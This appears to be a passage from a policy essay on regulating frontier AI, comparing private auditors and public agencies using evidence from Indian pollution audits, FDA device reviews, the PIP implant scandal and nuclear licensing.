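Plants under the new system also cut their pollution. Six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that it was lower on average by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. An honest report put them at the greatest risk, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. More accurate reports might have changed little without a regulator willing to act on them.

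The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most, though they found some separate evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. But the old system already had rotation, recertification and the threat of losing a licence, and these had not kept the auditors honest.

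That is a bad sign for the American state laws, which rely heavily on similar safeguards. SB 813 lets a developer choose and pay its auditor, and has no equivalent of the back-checks. Illinois also has the developer hire its auditor. Anthropic's proposed shared fund would change who pays the auditor, but developers might still choose. AI auditors may care more about their reputations than the Gujarat auditors did, because they have a few well-known clients, and journalists read their reports. But reputation protects the public only if someone eventually discovers the bad audits.

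Back-checks are also harder in AI. Any competent laboratory can measure smoke from a chimney, but retesting a model requires the same version of the model, similar computing power and people who know how to draw out its abilities. If 20 submissions a year would keep 45 reviewers busy, as assumed earlier, repeating the work on a fifth of the submissions would take nine reviewers. The team would need to be larger than that, because nine people could hardly cover biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and machine learning, but it could still be much smaller than one that reviewed everything.

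### Private review of medical devices

The FDA has let private organisations review some medical devices since the late 1990s. A company with a lower-risk device can pay an accredited organisation to review its application, and the organisation sends the FDA a recommendation. The FDA then has 30 days to decide. Congress excluded the riskiest devices from the scheme and, at first, permanent implants as well.

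Only a small share of companies have used the scheme. FDA staff often repeated the private reviews because they did not trust them, so companies lost much of the time they might have saved. In 2018 the agency published a plan to train the reviewers better and audit them, so that its own staff could stop routinely repeating the work. The scheme has been cautious, but it has not relieved the FDA of much work. The agency could at least tell that some reviews were poor, because it still employed people who did the same job.

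Europe gives private certifiers more power. Before a company can sell a higher-risk medical device there, a certifier that it chooses and pays must approve it, and no government agency repeats the review. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker, used the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. For years PIP secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it always gave advance notice, and PIP's employees hid the evidence.

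French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women around the world had received PIP implants. PIP's founder went to prison. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it too. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that certifiers did not have to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records unless they had evidence of a problem. In 2021 a Paris appeal court nevertheless found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

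Even without a chemist, an auditor might have become suspicious by comparing the number of implants PIP sold with the amount of approved silicone it had bought. The certifier checked what the company presented, much as an AI auditor might read a developer's test report without asking for the records of abandoned runs. But the French authorities also let the implants stay on sale for about a decade, so government inspection did not work well either.

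The EU then required surprise inspections and tests of sample products, and governments began checking the certifiers more closely. These tighter standards led to a shortage of certifiers, even in an established industry. Fewer than 40 had qualified under the new law by early 2023, and they could not keep up with the work, so the EU had to give manufacturers of older devices until 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates.

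### Who would audit the auditors?

Private auditors take over some of the government's work but also create new work, because somebody has to decide what a good audit involves. Accountants can rely on standards their profession has developed over generations, but a useful AI test can become obsolete in months. If the auditors write the standards, the government has to judge whether those standards are strict enough. If industry committees write them, officials may simply adopt the industry's view, as Japan's regulator did with its method for estimating tsunamis.

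Someone also has to inspect the auditors. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. As Duflo and colleagues note, the board decides who may carry out audits, investigates auditors and sets fines. Its budget reached about $400 million in 2025. An AI equivalent would cost far less because it would oversee only a few audits, but its staff would need to be at least as skilled as the auditors.

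The auditors would need the same people. The federal testing centre would lose about a third of its technical staff if private firms hired ten of its specialists. Competing firms would also divide the few available experts among themselves, so three firms might each have one virologist when a single public body could have had all three. Ball expects some of the auditors' staff to come from developers and to own shares in them. He suggests making these people sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the auditors' boards and limiting the proportion of staff they make up. Each rule would make the auditors more independent but would also make it harder for them to recruit.

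The auditors' independence would be fragile while they had so few clients. A firm paid equally by five developers would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

Schuett and colleagues want regulators and third parties to oversee developers together while governments urgently build their own expertise. Evidence from Gujarat supports this combination. Private auditors took nearly all the measurements there, and a small number of independent checks made those measurements much more accurate.

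### What private auditors do better

Private auditors can pay market salaries and buy new software without a long procurement process. Ball expects small private bodies to be quicker than an agency at using AI to write tests and monitor developers continuously. Competing bodies could also try different methods and specialise, with one concentrating on open-weight models and another on robotics.

The record so far partly supports him. Some of the best outside tests of frontier models have come from private groups such as METR and SecureBio. But neither group had to decide whether OpenAI could release a model, and neither depended on OpenAI's approval to stay in business. UK AISI has also done excellent work inside a government, while paying far less than the industry does.

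Developers would pay for most audits, directly or indirectly. A legislature could instead collect that money as a fee and let a public agency offer higher salaries, as Congress did for scientists at the FDA. This weakens higher pay as an argument for private auditors. The private sector's speed is harder to reproduce, because an agency that spends public money will always have to follow rules on hiring and purchasing.

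A government could try to combine private skill with the incentives that worked in Gujarat by collecting a fee from developers, assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed rate and having its own testers repeat some of the work. But this would remove much of the competition that Ball values. Under his proposal, private regulators keep costs down and try new methods because developers can switch to a rival. Developers could also use that freedom to leave an auditor who finds too many problems.

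## Do the nuclear and drug comparisons hold for AI?

Neither the FDA nor the NRC has reviewed a product quite like a frontier model, so some of their methods may not suit an AI regulator. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, calls the work on domestic safety rules "quite optimistic" about building on nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The AI Now Institute, which brought experts together to discuss the FDA, is more cautious. Its 2024 report calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency.

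*Certified Safe* favours licensing but lists the obstacles to its own scheme, rating each as shallow, blurry or deep. It rates the shortage of government talent as only blurry, which implies that hiring experts is easier than overcoming the deep obstacles. These include deciding what a developer must prove, finding tests that prove it, choosing which models to cover and avoiding long delays.

### Where the knowledge is

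The nuclear comparison does not hold for the source of expertise. The Atomic Energy Commission began with more knowledge than the companies it regulated, whereas frontier AI developed inside private companies. *Certified Safe* cites figures showing that about 5% of people with doctorates in AI work in government, compared with about 9% of all people with doctorates.

The FDA is a closer match, because drug companies have always known more than the agency about their own products. The agency caught up partly because the law required every company to hand over its data, including results that competitors never saw. *Certified Safe* predicts that an AI regulator will build a similar private store of experiments, testing methods and knowledge about which developers are reliable.

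*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) found that public bodies in aviation, healthcare and nuclear cybersecurity had learned through continued access to company information. Over time, these bodies could write standard guidelines and leave more of the auditing to private firms. Companies may not voluntarily share what they learn, and the study gives the example of oil companies' research on climate change.

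The FDA could recruit from hospitals and medical schools, where people learned to run trials without working for a drug company, but few universities can afford to train a frontier model. An AI regulator would therefore have to learn more of its science from the developers. The drug comparison holds here only if the law requires developers to give the regulator access, since a developer can end a voluntary agreement whenever it likes.

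### Regulating before the science is settled

Before a company may launch a rocket, it must show the FAA that the expected number of casualties is no more than 0.0001 per launch, or one for every 10,000 launches. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a frontier model. *Certified Safe* quotes Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines. The two argue that approval works in a "world of large samples and well-defined risks" and that AI does not fit that description.

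A regulator might manage without setting a number for acceptable risk by requiring developers to reduce risk as far as practicable. It would still need a list of the ways a model could cause serious harm. *Certified Safe* warns of the "Lucretius problem", the mistake of assuming that future disasters will be no worse than past ones.

Supporters of early regulation can point out that the older agencies also started before the science was settled. The FDA began reviewing the safety of new drugs 24 years before the law required controlled trials. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed large reactors with little experimental evidence on emergency cooling. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) notes that many nuclear rules resulted from the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The AI Now Institute points out that much of the knowledge of how drugs work also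 came later, because the FDA gave companies a reason to find out.

A regulator also doesn't need a full explanation of how a product works. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), a workshop report, points out that researchers can show that a drug is effective without fully understanding its mechanism.

This history is a good argument against waiting, but it doesn't show that an AI agency could soon work as the FDA does now. When Congress required controlled trials of drugs in 1962, medicine already had the method. British researchers had published a randomised trial of streptomycin, a tuberculosis drug, in 1948. Reactor engineers could likewise build a model core and see whether cooling water reached it. AI has no test with the same standing, and even the designers of existing tests can miss flaws in them. The older agencies also learned a lot from disasters,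 and it would be terrible to rely on that for AI if the first disaster were very large.

A skilled AI reviewer could still reject a weak argument for safety, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide, without proving that the product is dangerous. But the agency would mislead the public if people took its approval to mean as much as the FDA's approval of a well-tested drug.

### Months of review, weeks between models

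If OpenAI had submitted GPT-5.6 for review in July 2026, and the review had followed the FDA's standard timetable for a new drug, OpenAI would have received an answer in July 2027. It had already released GPT-6.2 Astra by November 2026. The NRC's review of NuScale's first reactor took even longer, at 41 months.

AI reviews could be much shorter than drug reviews. Clinical trials can take up to a decade in total, and *Certified Safe* notes that most experiments on models run far faster once they are written. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) points to the FDA's quicker routes for medical devices, which can take three to six months. The agency cleared IDx-DR, an AI tool that detects eye disease in people with diabetes, in two months. But IDx-DR answers one medical question about one kind of image, so its reviewers had far less to check than reviewers of a frontier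 model would.

Even a short review could cost an AI developer more than a longer one costs a drug company. Suppose a drug has 12 years on the market before cheap copies arrive. A ten-month review uses up about 7% of that time. If an AI model stays ahead of its competitors for only four months, a six-week review uses up about a third of that lead. The developer loses less if its rivals face the same review, but foreign rivals might not.

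Starting the review before training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, would help. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval regulation could even require developers to make a safety case before they begin building a model. That case would be provisional, because nobody can test abilities a model doesn't have yet. But the agency could check the developer's security and testing plans early, leaving only the final results to review once the model is finished. The older agencies' early meetings with companies suit AI better than their long formal reviews.

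### A product with no stated use

The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, so its reviewers can weigh the benefits for those patients against the harms. An AI developer may sell the same model to programmers, schools and biologists. The AI Now Institute therefore thinks FDA-style review suits specific applications best. It says that identifying every possible harm from the underlying model may be "intractable", and that financial regulators' approach to systemic risk may be a better guide. It also wants developers to show what benefit a system offers, which is hard for a product with no stated use.

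*Certified Safe* calls it a mistake to regulate only applications. A thief could steal a model's weights before anyone builds an application with it, and a developer could use a dangerous model internally without selling it. The Hugging Face break-in strengthens this argument, because a regulator of commercial applications would have had no reason to look at the unreleased model behind most of it.

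The two positions can be combined. An AI agency could examine models for a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, though it could not claim to have found every danger. It could leave mistakes in medical advice to the FDA.

The specialist agencies may not be ready for their part either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that most AI devices the FDA oversees are narrow systems and that it has authorised no generative ones. The paper suggests that the agency may lack the tools to evaluate generative devices. But the lack of authorisations is weak evidence of this, because perhaps few companies have applied.

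*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Critics of nuclear comparisons say that AI lacks the centralised control and clear physical limits of nuclear weapons. The paper responds that its comparison is with power stations. That avoids the arms race but not the problem of physical limits. A reactor stays where it was built, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computers can run the model elsewhere.

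Listing possible accidents and analysing each one, as nuclear regulators do, would still be useful for AI. The list isn't always complete, even for a machine with one purpose, such as a reactor. For example, NuScale did not follow up the boron problem until the NRC's advisory committee raised it.

### Products that keep changing

A pill's composition normally stays the same from year to year. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act treats an AI system similarly, as something a developer can define at release, with risks that stay fairly stable afterwards.

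In one experiment, Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. A later version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* that version lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A test at Anthropic would have been a poor guide to how the system performed at the newspaper.

Customers can also get more out of a model by letting it work for longer, as UK AISI's tests with higher token limits showed. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warns that rules tied to the amount of computation used in training can miss these gains. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the Commission can also designate models on other grounds. Caputo thought that progress from larger training runs might be slowing, but the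 warning would hold even if it were not.

In the EU and the UK, a company can make a minor change to a medicine and notify the regulator, but it needs approval before making a major one (*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, 2025). The paper suggests that a licensing system for AI models could similarly require new approval for major modifications.

The difficulty is deciding which changes are major. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused far fewer dangerous questions than GPT-6 Astra, but an official who looked only at the weights would have seen no difference between them. The drug rules could work for AI if the agency judged a change by its effects. To do that, it would need staff who can test the new version.

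The NRC's resident inspectors are a better precedent for overseeing changes in how customers use a model. An inspector at an AI company could review new kinds of use and whatever the company's monitoring tools had flagged. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, customers can alter their own copies where no inspector will see them. Neither the FDA nor the NRC has had to deal with anything similar.

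### How closely does AI resemble other regulated industries?

Stein and colleagues tried to answer this more systematically by comparing nine auditing systems, eight American and one European. They rated each industry from 1 to 3 on factors such as possible harm to outsiders, how uncertain the risks are, how much it costs to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Public bodies generally did more of the checking themselves in industries with high scores.

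The study also adjusted the size of some public bodies to match an AI industry with annual revenue of $25 billion, its figure for the United States in 2024.

| Industry | Average score | Actual public staff | Staff scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 2.7 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 2.4 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 2.3 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
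| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.9 | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
| Financial securities | 1.5 | 30 | Fewer than 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.4 | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7–2.9 | | |

AI's possible scores range from just above financial securities to above nuclear cybersecurity, so the method can't show which industry AI most resembles. Also, the study's nuclear case covers cybersecurity rather than reactor design, and its FDA case covers medical software rather than drugs.

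Stein and colleagues conclude that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of people to audit AI. They call their estimates rough, partly justified by how much the adjustment in the table changes the actual staff counts, raising 40 nuclear specialists to at least 1,250 and lowering 1,200 device specialists to at most 200. An industry's revenue is also a weak indicator of how many models need review. The estimate from medical devices is close to the 160 to 185 people in the Institute for Progress's equipped centre, but that may be a coincidence.

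Their advice on who should do which tests depends less on these numbers. They want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings or to sensitive information. Private auditors under public supervision could run standard question-and-answer tests and check how a company manages its risks. But the study describes who audits each industry and does not measure how well the auditing works. It also treats aviation as a case of heavy public involvement, even though manufacturers' employees make most of the findings on their own companies' aircraft.

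### Would an expert agency protect today's methods and companies?

A sceptic could oppose even a well-staffed agency, because it might fix today's methods in law and shield today's developers from competition. The AI Now Institute quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who call AI licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation". Some large companies have asked for licensing. Microsoft lobbied for a licensing scheme, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that he would create an agency to license the most capable systems. The institute wants stricter regulation but accepts that the FDA's hurdles have reduced competition between drug companies.

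*Certified Safe* rates the burden on new companies as a shallow problem, because licensing would cover only the largest projects, which few small companies can afford anyway, and the government could subsidise newcomers. But falling training costs may undermine this reasoning. In 2024 *Certified Safe* cited an estimate that training a model at its proposed threshold, which then cost more than $150 million, would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. If the agency kept the threshold fixed, it would soon have to license small companies and universities. If it raised the threshold, it might miss dangerous models. *Certified Safe* rates this threshold problem as deep, so the burden on newcomers is shallow only if the agency can solve it.

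*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) rejects the idea that a country must give up innovation to get safety, though it concedes that badly designed rules cause harmful delays. It cites legal scholars who say that people often claim regulation will "kill innovation" without substantiated evidence. For drugs, however, the comparison with Britain is some evidence that American regulation did reduce the number of new medicines. Licensing would probably also favour large AI companies somewhat. A fee proportional to revenue would reduce that advantage, but a large company would still find it easier to prepare the evidence needed for a licence.

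Old methods can also persist in nuclear regulation, where NuScale had to deal with rules written for older reactors. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* claims that an AI approval scheme would "necessarily have the flexibility and agility" that earlier ones lack, because Congress could leave the detailed rules to agencies. That claim is too confident, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* in 2024 that courts may no longer defer to an agency's reading of a law just because the law is unclear. The AI Now Institute therefore advises legislators to state explicitly which questions the agency may settle. Otherwise, a developer could challenge a new testing rule in court, and the agency might keep an outdated rule to avoid the case.

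Expert staff can make this problem better or worse. An official with only a checklist has to reject an unfamiliar safety argument or accept it on trust, while a specialist may be able to see that it works. But specialists can also become attached to the methods they know. The law could help by specifying the danger a developer has to rule out but letting the developer choose the method. This might be harder on new companies, though, because a small developer may find it cheaper to follow a checklist than to persuade a specialist.
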